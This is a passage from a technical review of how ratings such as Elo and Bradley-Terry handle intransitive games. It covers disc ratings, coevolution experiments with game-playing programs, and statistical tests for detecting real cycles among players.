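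Win totals can't be used to detect a poor fit either. *To stay discovered* proves that, apart from extreme cases, any possible set of expected win totals also occurs in some Bradley-Terry game.

Tang and colleagues report that Elo can misrank strongly transitive games when the schedule is uneven, however many games the players play. Suppose that, among four players, players 1 and 2 each win 90% of their games against player 4, and in every other pairing the player with the lower number wins 55%. Player 1 then does at least as well as player 2 against everybody. If the only games are 1 against 3, 3 against 4, and 2 against 4, player 1's rating settles 35 points above player 3's, which settles 35 above player 4's, while player 2's settles 382 above player 4's. Elo therefore puts player 2 ahead of player 1 by 312 points, although player 1 would win 55% of the games between them.

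### A rating with two numbers: strength and consistency

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, in what they call a disc rating. When the game is transitive, the forecast takes the form

P(i beats j) = σ(v_i v_j (s_i − s_j))

where σ is the logistic function, s is the player's strength and v, which is positive, is the player's consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite. Consistency decides by how much: a player with a high v beats weaker players reliably and loses to stronger ones just as reliably, while a player with a low v has results close to 50% against everyone. If every v is 1, the formula is Elo's.

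The game that Elo misranked fits exactly when each player has a consistency as well as a strength. One solution gives player 1 a strength of 2.01 and a consistency of 0.1, player 2 a strength of 1.05 and a consistency of 2.09, and player 3 a strength of 0 and a consistency of 1. Player 1 is the strongest but erratic, so it has only a 55% chance of beating either opponent.

The general formula is σ(u_i v_j − v_i u_j), with strength equal to u/v, and it can also represent cycles. If each player is plotted as a point with coordinates u and v, a player beats everyone who lies within half a turn in one direction around the origin. If all the points lie on one side of a line through the origin, their angles give a ranking. If they surround the origin, the players form a loop, as in the running example, where the points can sit 120 degrees apart at equal distances from the origin. Bertrand and colleagues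 prove that, apart from borderline cases, a single disc gives either a complete ranking or a cycle through all the players. With only three players, one disc fits any win-probability matrix exactly, so only the positions of the points are informative, not the quality of the fit.

Larger games may need several discs added together in log-odds, and at most one of them can be transitive. To test the method, Bertrand and colleagues mixed an additive game with a cyclic one in varying proportions, hid 20% of the pairings and predicted them from the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

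| Share of the additive game | Elo | One disc | Two discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| 0% | 28 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

One disc helps little in the middle of the range, because the game combines a ranking with a cycle and a single disc can represent only one of them.

Bertrand and colleagues then tested the ratings on win-probability matrices from real games, most of them played by computer programs. On average, the disc rating forecast hidden pairings better than both Elo and multi-dimensional Elo, and it used fewer numbers per player than multi-dimensional Elo. The gains were largest in games known for cycles, such as Kuhn poker, which is played with a three-card deck. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, extra discs did not improve the forecasts, and the researchers could not explain why.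 On matrices of pure noise, more discs made forecasts worse.

For human players, Bertrand and colleagues used 4.7 million games from the chess site Lichess and 1.7 million from StarCraft II tournaments. Among chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted disc was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The disc rating predicted StarCraft II results better than Elo only after they added a penalty that pulled every consistency towards 1, which makes the rating more like Elo. Even then, the improvement was smaller than for the computer programs.

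In the title of their paper, "transitive" means that a game's largest disc is transitive, so the smaller discs can still contain cycles. Restricting the chess data to pairs with more than 80 games also leaves out most pairs of players. Tang and colleagues object that a matrix of win rates poorly represents real records, which contain single wins and losses and in which most pairs never meet.

### Putting the favourite first

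Elo gets the order wrong in transitive games when a few large advantages outweigh many small ones in the average. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2024) shrinks the large advantages before computing the ratings. It writes each chance p as an edge x = 2p − 1, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and replaces x with tanh(βx)/β. Because tanh levels off at ±1, a large β makes all the edges nearly the same size. A player's average then depends mostly on how many opponents the player is favoured to beat, and in a transitive game that count gives the correct ranking. Inverting the transformation turns the resulting Elo forecasts back into chances.

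When all pairs meet equally often, Elo ranks players by average win rate. An inequality in Vadori and Savani's proof then implies that Elo always orders n players correctly if the game is transitive and the largest edge is less than n/(n − 2) times the smallest. The largest edge can be almost twice the smallest with four players, but only 2% larger with 100, so the guarantee hardly ever applies without the transformation.

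One of their examples has four players, ranked 1 to 4 in the correct order:

| Pairing | True chance | Elo | Transformed Elo, β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 94% | 78% | 57% |
| 1 against 3 | 60% | 66% | 58% |
| 1 against 4 | 73% | 82% | 100% |
| 2 against 3 | 53% | 35% | 50.2% |
| 2 against 4 | 53% | 55% | 54% |
| 3 against 4 | 81% | 70% | 54% |

Elo puts player 3 above player 2. The transformation corrects that, but its forecasts are much worse than Elo's for several pairings, so it is suited to ranking players, not forecasting games. It also relies on knowing the favourite in each pairing, which is hardest to determine when the edge is small. A player with a 53% chance of winning each game loses a 100-game series about a quarter of the time, and the transformation gives that wrong result nearly as much weight as a 94% favourite's win. Updating it game by game would also require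 a running win rate for every pair.

The disc rating can fail on transitive games too. In the four-player example, its transitive disc also puts player 3 above player 2. Vadori and Savani found a five-player transitive game that splits into two cyclic discs when the split is applied to the edges rather than the log-odds. A cyclic disc in a fitted model therefore doesn't prove that the game has a cycle.

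Their own decomposition uses a neural network that matches the favourite in each pairing first and the size of the advantage second. It gives a transitive game no cyclic part and gives all players in a cycle the same score. They tested it on random samples of up to 100 players from nine games, hiding 10% of the pairings. The table gives the percentage of pairings with the correct favourite for five of the nine games.

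| Game | Elo | Three discs | Vadori and Savani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blotto (five soldiers, three battlefields) | 71 | 99 | 99 |
| Kuhn poker | 81 | 92 | 96 |
| Go on a 4×4 board | 84 | 93 | 97 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II programs) | 86 | 92 | 95 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 93 | 96 | 98 |

These percentages include the pairings used to fit the models, and a model with three discs has six numbers per player while Elo has one, so much of the improvement over Elo is to be expected.

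The same experiment also shows that the existence of a cycle can reveal little about how often Elo picks the right favourite. In 67 of the 81 samples, a single cycle ran through every player, yet Elo named the right favourite in most pairings. If 100 players formed a perfect ranking except that the last beat the first, a cycle would run through all of them. Vadori and Savani's method would give them all the same score, although the ranking would correctly predict the favourite in 4,949 of the 4,950 pairings.

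### Is the game additive, and is there a cycle?

A test has to distinguish a failure of additivity from a cycle, because additivity depends on the sizes of the log-odds, while a cycle depends only on who is the favourite in each pairing.

A transitive game can have a larger cyclic component than a game with a cycle, so the component's size alone does not show whether a cycle exists. The component is 0.73 in the transitive game where player 1 narrowly beats both of the others. It is 0.66 in the cycle where the favourites win 80%, 60% and 55% of the time, and only 0.04 in a cycle where each favourite wins 51% of the time. With three players, a cycle exists only if the component is large enough to outweigh every rating gap that runs against the loop.

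Poor fit is easy to confuse with a cycle because of the vocabulary. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) developed tests of additivity for numerical results such as winning margins. They call three items "cyclical" whenever the average margins around the loop do not sum to zero. By that definition, three teams are cyclical if A beats B by 5 points on average, B beats C by 5 and A beats C by 12, even though the teams clearly rank A, B, C. Singh and Davidov report persistent cyclical structure among National Basketball Association teams, which is evidence that the margins aren't additive but doesn't show that any three teams beat one another in a loop. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* comes closer to testing for such loops, since weak transitivity fails only when there is a cycle or a loop that includes ties.

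## Experiments with game-playing programs: rating forecasts against results

Computer programs are convenient for studying cycles because a saved program does not change, and an experimenter can run thousands of games between any two programs. If ratings fit such a tournament badly, the cause cannot be improving players or missing pairings. Most of these experiments come from research on coevolution, which improves programs by making them play each other.

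### Why cycles hinder coevolution

A coevolutionary algorithm starts with a population of programs, often random ones. It scores each program by its results against the others, drops the weakest and replaces them with altered copies of the strongest. Many repetitions can produce good players without expert advice, and the opposition gets harder as the programs improve. However, a program's score depends on which other programs are in the population. If most programs play something like rock, a paper-like program does well and spreads. That favours scissors, and then rock again, so each generation beats the previous one but not the one two generations back.

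Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Because of such problems, Samothrakis and Lucas (2011), in *Approximating n-player behavioural strategy nash equilibria using coevolution*, question what the end product of a coevolutionary run can achieve.

Ratings can make this circling look like progress. Suppose that each new champion plays only the previous champion and wins 70% of the games, and that the strategies repeat every three generations. Because the schedule has no loops, the ratings fit every result, and each champion is rated 147 points above its predecessor. Generation 10 is then rated 1,325 points above generation 1, which implies a 99.95% chance of winning. But the two play the same strategy, so the true chance is 50%. Detecting the error requires games between distant generations.

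Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, separates cycles built into a game from cycles across generations. Rock-paper-scissors has a built-in cycle even if nobody changes strategy. A cycle across generations appears only when players adjust their strategies over repeated rounds and then return to ones they had abandoned.

An algorithm can make progress even in a game whose rules create a cycle. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals studied games in which each player is a pair of numbers. In one game, the players compare either their first numbers or their second numbers, whichever are closer, and the player with the larger number wins. So (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), which beats (2, 1), which beats (0, 0). Their simplest algorithm keeps one player, changes it slightly at random, and keeps the new version if it beats the old one.

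Funes and Pujals prove that, when the same changes win from every starting point, the player drifts in the average direction of the winning changes. In the game above, that direction is towards larger numbers, so the player improves despite the cycles. If the winning changes cancel out exactly, the player wanders at random. In a third, deceptive kind of game, every player beats its predecessor, yet later players are almost certain to lose to early ones. Playing many altered copies against each other in a round robin and keeping the best one solves the deceptive case, but not the case where the winning changes cancel out.

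### Early measures of progress

One way to check for progress is to count how often the newest champion beats earlier champions. Funes and Pujals credit this idea to Cliff and Miller. The check requires the old opponents to be available, which was impossible in the Tron experiment of the late 1990s. Tron is a video game in which each player leaves a wall behind and loses by crashing into one. Programs evolved against each other, and the best then played people over the internet.

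The human players came and went as they liked, so programs faced different opponents. At first, the system gave a program points for doing better than average against each person it played. Funes explains in *From the Red Queen Effect to Statistical Fitness* that programs only slightly better than average collected so many points over a long career that a newcomer could win every game and still rank below them. The system picked better players when it used a rating fitted to the paired results, which accounted for the strength of the opponents.

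Funes reports in *Evolution as Learning* that, by this rating, the system as a whole began below 70% of the human players and finished in the top 5%. The rating measures progress but can't test for cycles, because it assumes that one scale fits everybody. That assumption may have been too simple. All the programs that played people had been among the best against other programs, but Funes found in *Distribution of Players* that their strength against people ranged from very bad to very good.

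Other researchers focused on preventing cycles. By 2004, some algorithms kept an archive of past opponents that new programs had to face, and they made steady progress on test games with built-in cycles. Archives can help in transitive games too, because a small population can lose a useful opponent and then lose the ability to beat it.

### Measuring the gap between forecasts and results

Samothrakis, Lucas and colleagues (2013), in *Coevolving Game-Playing Agents*, turned ratings into a measure of cycling. They blame cycling for much of coevolution's tendency to produce mediocre players, and they propose a set of measurements to identify it in a population. Richter describes the one based on ratings, which works as follows:

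1. The programs play a tournament.
2. A rating system, such as Elo or Bradley-Terry, turns the results into one number per program.
3. The ratings give a forecast for every pairing.
4. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the actual results are from the forecasts.

For one pairing, let p be the share of games that i won against j, and let q be the forecast. The divergence of the results from the forecast is

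D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Its average over all games gives one figure for the tournament.

In the running example, each favourite wins 70% of the time and every forecast is 50%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), which is 0.236 − 0.153, or about 0.082 nats per game. This equals the difference between the two log losses given earlier, 0.693 for the ratings and 0.611 for a forecaster who knows the true chances. In general, a forecast's log loss is the lowest achievable loss plus the divergence. After 28 games, the true chances typically make the record about ten times as probable as the ratings do.

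The divergence depends on the order of p and q. With the forecast first, it is 0.087 in the running example, but it is infinite whenever one program has won every game of a pairing. Putting the results first keeps it finite, provided that the ratings are finite.

Samothrakis and colleagues also designed a coevolutionary algorithm that tries to minimise cycling in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They tested it on the board game Othello with weighted piece counters, programs that assign a value to each square and judge a position by adding up the values of the squares each side holds. The algorithm found extremely strong players of this type. This is evidence that the algorithm works, but it doesn't show that the measurements had found true cycles.

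### The intransitivity index

The intransitivity index is a simpler measure that counts the cyclic triples in a tournament, without using ratings or forecasts. N players form N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 groups of three, but with more than three players, not all of these can be cyclic. With five players, at most 5 of the 10 groups can be, and with 101 players, at most 26% can. Richter gives the total number of groups as the maximum of the index, which is correct only for three players.

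If every pair plays exactly one game, the win totals are enough to compute the index. A group of three that isn't a loop has exactly one player who beat both of the others, and a player with s wins has beaten s(s − 1)/2 pairs of opponents. The number of loops is therefore the number of groups of three minus the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all players. If five players finish with 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, the number of loops is 10 − 6 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1.

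The Bradley-Terry fit uses the same win totals, and the log loss of its forecasts on that round robin also depends only on them. So in a tournament with one game per pair, both the index and the divergence measure how evenly the wins are spread, and neither can distinguish a field full of cycles from a field of equal players. In a large field, the highest possible share of three-player groups that form a cycle is barely above the quarter expected if coin flips decided every game.

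The measures are more informative when each pair plays many games, because the index can count whoever won most of a pair's games as the winner and the divergence can use the actual win rates. This table gives the expected divergence after a very long tournament for six three-player games, most of them from earlier sections. The last column is the chance that one game per pair produces a loop.

| Chances | Cycle? | Divergence (nats per game) | Chance of a loop |
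|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% round a loop | yes | 0.082 | 37% |
| 80%, 60%, 55% round a loop | yes | 0.049 | 30% |
| 1 beats 2 and 3 55% of the time, 2 beats 3 90% | no | 0.049 | 25% |
| 60%, 60%, 60% round a loop | yes | 0.020 | 28% |
| 51%, 51%, 51% round a loop | yes | 0.0002 | 25% |
| all pairings 50% | no | 0 | 25% |

The second and third games have the same divergence, although only one of them has a cycle. The third game's divergence is more than twice that of a cycle whose favourites win 60% of the time. So a large divergence, like the other kinds of poor fit described earlier, can show that a game isn't additive but doesn't prove that it has a cycle.

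With enough games, the index detects cycles directly because it depends only on which program in each pair is the favourite. It would be 1 for every cycle in the table, including the 51% one, and 0 for the third game. But it is sensitive to close pairings. If two programs are tied after 100 games, the next game decides which counts as the winner, and with N programs each pair belongs to N − 2 groups of three. Among 32 programs, that one game could create or remove up to 30 cycles, while the divergence would hardly change.

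The last column shows another use for single games. In a strongly transitive game, the chance of a loop is at most b(1 − b), where b is the larger of the two chances between neighbours in the ranking, so it never exceeds 25%. If a group of programs replays the same round robin many times and forms loops much more often than that, the game isn't strongly transitive. It may still be weakly transitive, so frequent loops don't prove a cycle.

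### Richter's random game

Richter compared the two measures in a simulated game whose randomness he could adjust. N players play a series of round robins, with one game per pair in each. Chance alone decides the winner in a chosen share of the games, and the higher-rated player wins the rest. Elo updates the ratings after each round robin, and the new ratings are used in the next one.

A small example starts with five players rated 1600 and uses K = 15. In the first round robin, player 1 wins all four games, player 5 loses all four, and players 2, 3 and 4 form a loop with two wins each. Player 1 rises to 1630, player 5 drops to 1570, and the three players in the loop stay at 1600. In the second round robin, players 1 to 5 win 3, 3, 0, 2 and 2 games respectively. Players 1, 2 and 5 form one loop, and players 2, 4 and 5 form another. The ratings of players 1 to 5 become 1642, 1615, 1570, 1600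 and 1573.

The forecasts before the first round robin were all 50%, so their log loss would have been 0.693 for any results, including a perfect ranking. A Bradley-Terry model fitted afterwards can forecast the seven games involving player 1 or player 5 almost perfectly. Only the three games in the loop stay at 50%, so the average log loss falls to 0.208. The divergence can therefore depend more on when the ratings are fitted than on whether the results contain a cycle.

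Richter's main experiments used up to 32 players and five levels of randomness. For the detailed comparison with 16 players, he repeated each run of 1,000 round robins 100 times, discarding the first 200 round robins as a settling-in period. The index rose with the share of random games. The divergence rose in proportion to the index, and Richter concluded that the two measures were interchangeable in this game. His results did not show that the index was more brittle than the divergence.

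These findings provide little evidence about true cycles, because the game has none. At any date, the higher-rated player is the favourite in every pairing, unless chance decides all the games. Every cyclic triple therefore comes from upsets. If chance decides a share s of the games, the lower-rated player wins a share u = s/2 of all games, and a group of three players forms a cyclic triple with probability u(1 − u).

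| Games decided by chance | Upsets | Groups of three that form a loop | Log loss of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.031 |
| 20% | 10% | 9% | 0.325 |
| 50% | 25% | 19% | 0.562 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 23% | 0.662 |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 0.693 |

With only one result per pairing, p is 0 or 1, and the divergence equals the log loss. Most of that loss comes from luck that no forecaster could avoid. From 20% randomness upwards, this unavoidable loss is about three times the share of loops, which could explain why the two measures rose together. The ratings' own error is much smaller. With three players and 20% randomness, the favourite wins 90% of the time in each pairing, while Bradley-Terry forecasts 84% for neighbours and 96% for first against third. This misfit adds only 0.024 to the unavoidable loss of 0.325, and it isn't due to a cycle either.

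Both measures are highest when every game is a coin flip, so a researcher who applied them to single results could mistake an unpredictable game for a cyclic one.

### Cycles across generations

Richter also proposed measures for cycles across generations. He distinguishes a program's score in one round robin, which depends on its opponents at the time, from a broader estimate of its quality, which can be its rating or its average score over all round robins. If the algorithm favors programs with higher current scores but lower true quality, the population may return to strategies it had abandoned.

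One measure follows each player through three successive round robins and records a mismatch when the player's scores and ratings are not in the same order. In Richter's example, player 1's score falls from 4 to 3 and then to 1, while the rating rises from 1600 to 1630 and then to 1642. The other compares players within one round robin by adding up the differences between each player's rank by score and rank by rating.

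When there was little randomness, the first measure rose with the intransitivity index, but no clear relation remained when quality was estimated by average score instead of rating. With 16 players, the second measure did not vary with the index, though its average over time grew with the number of players and with randomness. Richter conjectured that the second measure was the more meaningful. He also found that players' scores, ratings and average scores hardly varied with the index at a given level of randomness, and took this to mean that built-in cycles had little effect on either kind of quality.

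A mismatch between score and rating can come from luck or from the Elo update itself. Player 1's score fell to three wins in the second round robin, but its rating still rose because the forecast was 2.2 wins. The game also cannot test for cycles across generations, because its players have only ratings and no strategies to abandon or rediscover. Such a test needs programs that change, and games between programs from different generations.

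Çakman (2008) compared rating forecasts with results for backgammon programs in *Analysing and Exploiting Transitivity to Coevolve Neural Network Backgammon Players*. Earlier, Pollack and Blair had trained a backgammon program by having a champion play slightly altered challengers, and reported apparent cycles among the later champions. Çakman first tried two methods designed for games with cycles. One gave extra credit for beating opponents that few others could beat, and the other added past champions as opponents. Neither did better than a plain round robin, which after 10 million games produced players that won 43% of games against a standard test program.

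Çakman then saved a champion at regular intervals during a run and made all the champions play each other. With 30 games per match, early champions often beat later ones, as they would in a cycle. With 200 games, the results showed almost steady improvement early in the run and were mixed only near the end, when the programs had nearly stopped improving. Dice make short matches unreliable. A program that wins 55% of its games loses a 30-game match about 23% of the time and a 200-game match about 7% of the time.

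To examine the mixed part, each champion played 10,000 games against the previous champion and another 10,000 against the one before that. If the programs had stopped improving because they were cycling, each should still have beaten its immediate predecessor. Instead, both sets of results settled close to 50%. Çakman found no loops in the data, even with margins of 1 or 2 percentage points. The standard error of a win rate over 10,000 games is half a percentage point, so the search could have missed a loop with much smaller margins. It could also have missed a loop among champions many generations apart. Still, the results are good evidence that noise produced the earlier cycles, since Pollack and Blair used at most eight games to judge each challenger.

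Other games seem to produce loops between generations. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied Core War, a game in which two or more programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The researchers used a language model to write and alter the programs. When they evolved each program against one fixed opponent, the programs together defeated or tied 96% of 294 human-written programs, but a single program did so against only 28% on average. Such specialized programs can easily form a loop, because beating the latest opponent is weak evidence that a program can beat the others.

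Kumar and colleagues then ran several rounds, evolving a new champion in each. In one version, the new champion had to beat only the previous one, while in another it had to beat as many as ten earlier ones. The longer history reduced the total number of cyclic triples among the champions across all runs by 77%. This agrees with the idea behind archives, although the count alone doesn't separate built-in loops from loops caused by upsets. If champions trained on a long history improved more clearly from round to round, there would be fewer close pairings and therefore fewer accidental loops.

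In all versions, even the one in which programs faced only the previous champion, new champions could defeat or tie with a growing share of 317 human-written programs over the rounds, averaged across 96 runs. So a run can contain many loops and still make progress, as Funes and Pujals had proved for their number games. The number of loops among champions is therefore a poor measure of whether coevolution has failed.

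### Scoring the forecasts on new games

If the same games supply both the ratings and the results, the divergence is positive even when the ratings assume the right model. Suppose 20 equally strong programs play 10 games per pairing. The true chances are all 50%, but the observed win rates vary randomly around 50%, and 20 ratings can't match the win rates of all 190 pairings. The measured divergence averages about 0.05 nats per game, the same as in the true cycle with chances of 80%, 60% and 55%.

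New games alone don't solve this. The win rates in 10 new games per pair would be just as scattered, and even a perfect forecast would show a divergence of about 0.05 from them. A better test compares the log loss of two forecasters on the new games, one using the ratings and the other using each pair's win rate in the old games. Adding one imaginary win for each side keeps the second forecaster from giving either side a chance of 0% or 100%.

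For the 20 equal programs, the win rates have a log loss of about 0.64 on the games they came from, and the ratings 0.69. This gap comes mostly from luck rather than from anything the ratings miss, and on new games the win rates do worse, at about 0.73 compared with 0.70 for the ratings. In the running example, with 50 games per pair to fit and new games to score, the ratings again score about 0.70, but the win rates score about 0.62 because the 70% advantages are real.

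This comparison can also miss a small effect. If the ratings are wrong by 5 percentage points in a typical even pairing, the true divergence is only 0.005. In a large field, each pair then needs about 100 games before its own win rate predicts results better than the ratings do. Richer models that share information between pairings may need fewer games.

If the gap between forecasts and results persists in new games, the game may have a cycle or may only be non-additive. With programs, an experimenter can settle this by picking the loop that looks most like a cycle in the old games and having its members play each other again. Only the new results should count, because the old ones were used to choose the loop. This was not possible in the Tron experiment, whose human opponents had gone, and it is not possible with most records of human games.

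## Telling a real cycle from chance and from changing skill

A replay shows whether a loop was luck only if it has enough games and the players have not changed since the first results.

### Loops among equal players

If ten equally strong players meet once each, they play 45 games and form 120 groups of three. Each group has a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle, so the expected number of cycles is 30. The standard deviation is 4.7, so totals of 25 or 35 are not unusual.

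Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith based a test on this count in 1940. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of loops divided by the largest number possible, which is 40 for ten players. A perfect ranking scores 1, and ten players whose games are decided by coin toss average 0.25. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) applies the same coefficient to rankings made by language models.

The test's null hypothesis is that every game is a coin flip. An unusually low count of loops suggests that the players have some order, while an ordinary count leaves the question open. If ten players have a true ranking and the better player wins 70% of the time in every pairing, they form 25 loops on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. This overlaps so much with the coin-flip range that the test would not reject the null hypothesis for most such tournaments.

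A high count is even less useful as evidence of cycles, since the maximum of 40 is only about two standard deviations above the coin-flip average of 30. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) studies a large population in which each player belongs at random to a rock, paper or scissors group. Players in the same group are evenly matched, and otherwise the usual rules apply. Three random players come from three different groups 2/9 of the time, in which case they always form a loop. They come from the same group 1/9 of the time and form a loop in a quarter of those cases. If exactly two share a group, the third beats both or loses to both, so there is no loop. The chance of a loop is therefore 2/9 + 1/36 = 1/4, so the average count is the same as for coin flips.

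The two populations differ in how often groups of four players produce a complete ranking. This happens 37.5% of the time with coin-flipping players and 45.8% of the time with players from the rock-paper-scissors population. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya use a mathematical result of this kind to test for coin flips. In a large population, the share of fully ranked groups of four matches the coin-flip rate only if essentially every pairing is even.

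If the players also have equal average win rates, any uneven pairing implies a real cycle. In a game without cycles, the top-ranked player is at least even against everyone, so they can average 50% only by being exactly even with everyone. The same argument applies to the next player, and so on down the ranking.

### Comparing a record with simulated tournaments

Real players are seldom equal, so a better comparison is with unequal players who have no cycle. The usual method is to fit Bradley-Terry to the record, use the fitted win probabilities to simulate thousands of tournaments with the same schedule, and count how many are at least as cyclic as the real one. If fewer than 5% are, luck alone is an unlikely explanation under that model.

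Counting loops can be badly misleading. Suppose ten players each play one another once and finish with 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 wins. These totals imply exactly 30 loops, the average if every game were a coin flip. But tournaments simulated from the fitted ratings average only 21 loops, so the real one looks unusually cyclic. Fitting turns luck into apparent differences in skill, which spreads the ratings too widely and makes the simulated results too orderly. With one game per pair, the simulated average always falls short of the real count by the sum of p(1 − p) over all pairings, where p is the fitted chance that one player beats the other.

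A safer measure is the gap between win rates and forecasts, with the ratings refitted to every simulated tournament just as they were fitted to the real one. Singh and Davidov suggest this version for Bradley-Terry:

R = Σ n_ij (win rate of i against j − forecast)²

In the running example, with 100 games per pair, each win rate is 20 percentage points from its forecast, so R is 3 × 100 × 0.2², or 12. If the three players were equal, R would average 0.25 and exceed 0.96 only 5% of the time.

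Singh and Davidov compared this kind of measure with a count of loops. They simulated numerical results, such as winning margins, for 30 items with ten comparisons per pair, and the true margins included two small loops that shared a pair. Both tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The measure based on squared gaps detected the intransitivity in 82% of simulations, while the count, which ignores the size of each advantage, detected it in 7.8%.

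Testing specific groups for loops can improve detection, but choosing the wrong groups can make it much worse. In another of their simulations, a test that used the correct list of three groups detected the loops 71% of the time, compared with 37% for the general measure. When the loops were larger but the test used the wrong list, it detected them only 35% of the time, while the general measure almost always detected them.

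Pairs with few games can also make loops harder to detect. In a very uneven schedule with one loop, the general measure succeeded 11% of the time when it included every pair, but 68% when it included only pairs with at least ten comparisons. Singh and Davidov also prove that, as the number of items grows, their general test cannot detect loops if the number of loops grows more slowly. Preliminary experiments suggest that the Bradley-Terry version works, but Singh and Davidov regard a more powerful test for wins and losses as an open problem.

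Singh and Davidov consider a cycle likely after a significant result, but not certain.

### Testing for the cycle itself

A test for a cycle needs a null hypothesis that includes every transitive game, not only the additive ones. Iverson and Falmagne published such a test in 1985. Biologists studying the choices of honey bees and gray jays have used a simpler method, testing each pairing separately against 50%. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each significantly more than half the time, the cycle is unlikely to be due to chance.

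If such a test finds no cycle, there may be none, or there may be too few games to detect one. Masaki Toyoda's *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* therefore reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting it is positive evidence for a ranking.

For three players, the test takes A's win rate against B, B's against C and C's against A. In a loop, all three are above 50% or all three are below. The test measures how strongly the results contradict each of these two possibilities and keeps the smaller figure. Each win rate x on the wrong side of 50% contributes

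2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)]

where n is the number of games per pair. With more players, the statistic is the smallest figure for any group of three, so the evidence for a whole ranking is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest group. Toyoda proves that the 5% threshold, 4.23 when n is large, is the same for any number of players.

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 games. Only C's 40% win rate against A contradicts the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which gives that loop a value of 4.03. The results contradict the opposite loop more strongly, so the statistic is the smaller value, 4.03, and the ranking is not quite established. With 61 wins in each pairing, the statistic rises to 4.9, which is enough to establish the ranking.

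In simulations with 100 to 900 games per pair and 2,000 trials per setting, the test never confirmed a ranking when there was a real cycle in which each favourite had a 60% chance of winning. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues assumes that no pairing is exactly even. When two pairings were even, its error rate rose well above 5% and grew with the number of games. Toyoda's test requires every pair to have played the same number of games, so it can't be used on most competitive records.

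### How many games it takes

If the favourite's true win rate in a pairing is 55%, a test against 50% at the 5% level needs about 780 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. A cycle needs three such advantages, and with 780 games per pair the chance of detecting all three is 0.8³, or 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,170 games per pair.

| Favourite's chance in each pairing | Games to detect one advantage | Games per pair to detect all three | Total games for the loop |
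|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 70 | 200 |
| 60% | 190 | 290 | 860 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,170 | 3,500 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 29,300 | 88,000 |

Showing that the game is not additive takes far fewer games than showing that it has a cycle. If each favourite wins 55% of the time, the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.60, and about 260 games per pair are enough to distinguish that sum from zero. The test pools the evidence from all three pairings, so no single pairing has to be convincing. But a transitive game can have the same sum, so with between about 260 and 1,170 games per pair, an analyst will often know that the ratings are wrong without knowing whether there is a cycle.

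These figures assume that the analyst chose the three players before seeing the results. An analyst who searches all 120 groups among ten players has 45 pairings to test, and some will look uneven by luck. Dividing the 5% level by 45 raises the requirement for 55% favourites to about 2,200 games per pair, or 100,000 games in all. It takes fewer games to run a small tournament and replay only its most suspicious loop, which requires 3,500 new games.

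Among exactly equal players, about a quarter of all groups of three will form a loop by chance, however many games they play. Even after a million games per pair, one player in each pair will have won slightly more than half. With more games, the winner's share moves closer to half, but the loops remain. A count of loops therefore needs a rule for how large a lead must be to qualify.

### Hamilton and colleagues' measure

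A measure of how cyclic a game is can be more informative than a yes-or-no test. Hamilton and colleagues use the two parts of the Hodge decomposition:

I = (1 + size of the cyclic component) / (1 + size of the transitive component)

The transitive component is the rating part. The size of either part is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, with every pairing appearing twice. A game in which every pairing is even has I = 1. A game is called predominantly transitive if I is below 1 and effectively intransitive if I is above 1.

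They tried the measure on simulated rock-paper-scissors players like those in the earlier examples. In one set of cases, the three players never chose paper. In another, each player favoured a different move and divided the remaining games equally between the other two. The first five rows of the table below show their cases, with the values the formula gives. The last two rows show invented games, added for comparison.

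| Players | Cycle? | I |
|---|---|---|
| Rock 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, otherwise scissors | no | 0.37 |
| Rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, otherwise scissors | no | 0.31 |
| Each favours a different move, 67% of the time | yes | 2.25 |
| Each favours a different move, 90% of the time | yes | 5.5 |
| Each favours a different move, 99.3% of the time | yes | 12.3 |
| A beats B 75%, B beats C 75%, A beats C 51% | no | 1.19 |
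| A beats B 51%, B beats C 51%, C beats A 90% | yes | 0.82 |

The measure I separates their own cases well, but the last two rows show that a cycle does not necessarily appear when I reaches 1. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, show that for three items with evenly spaced ratings, a cycle appears when the cyclic component in each pairing is more than twice the gap between neighbouring ratings. I passes 1 when the component is only about 1.4 times the gap, so between those two points the game is transitive even though I is above 1.

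Since I is a ratio, it can also fall while the misfit grows. From the first row to the second, the cyclic component rises from 0.03 to 0.17 per pairing, but the ratings spread out even more, so I falls. If the two outer players got even closer to always choosing the same move, I would rise again, towards a limit of 0.71.

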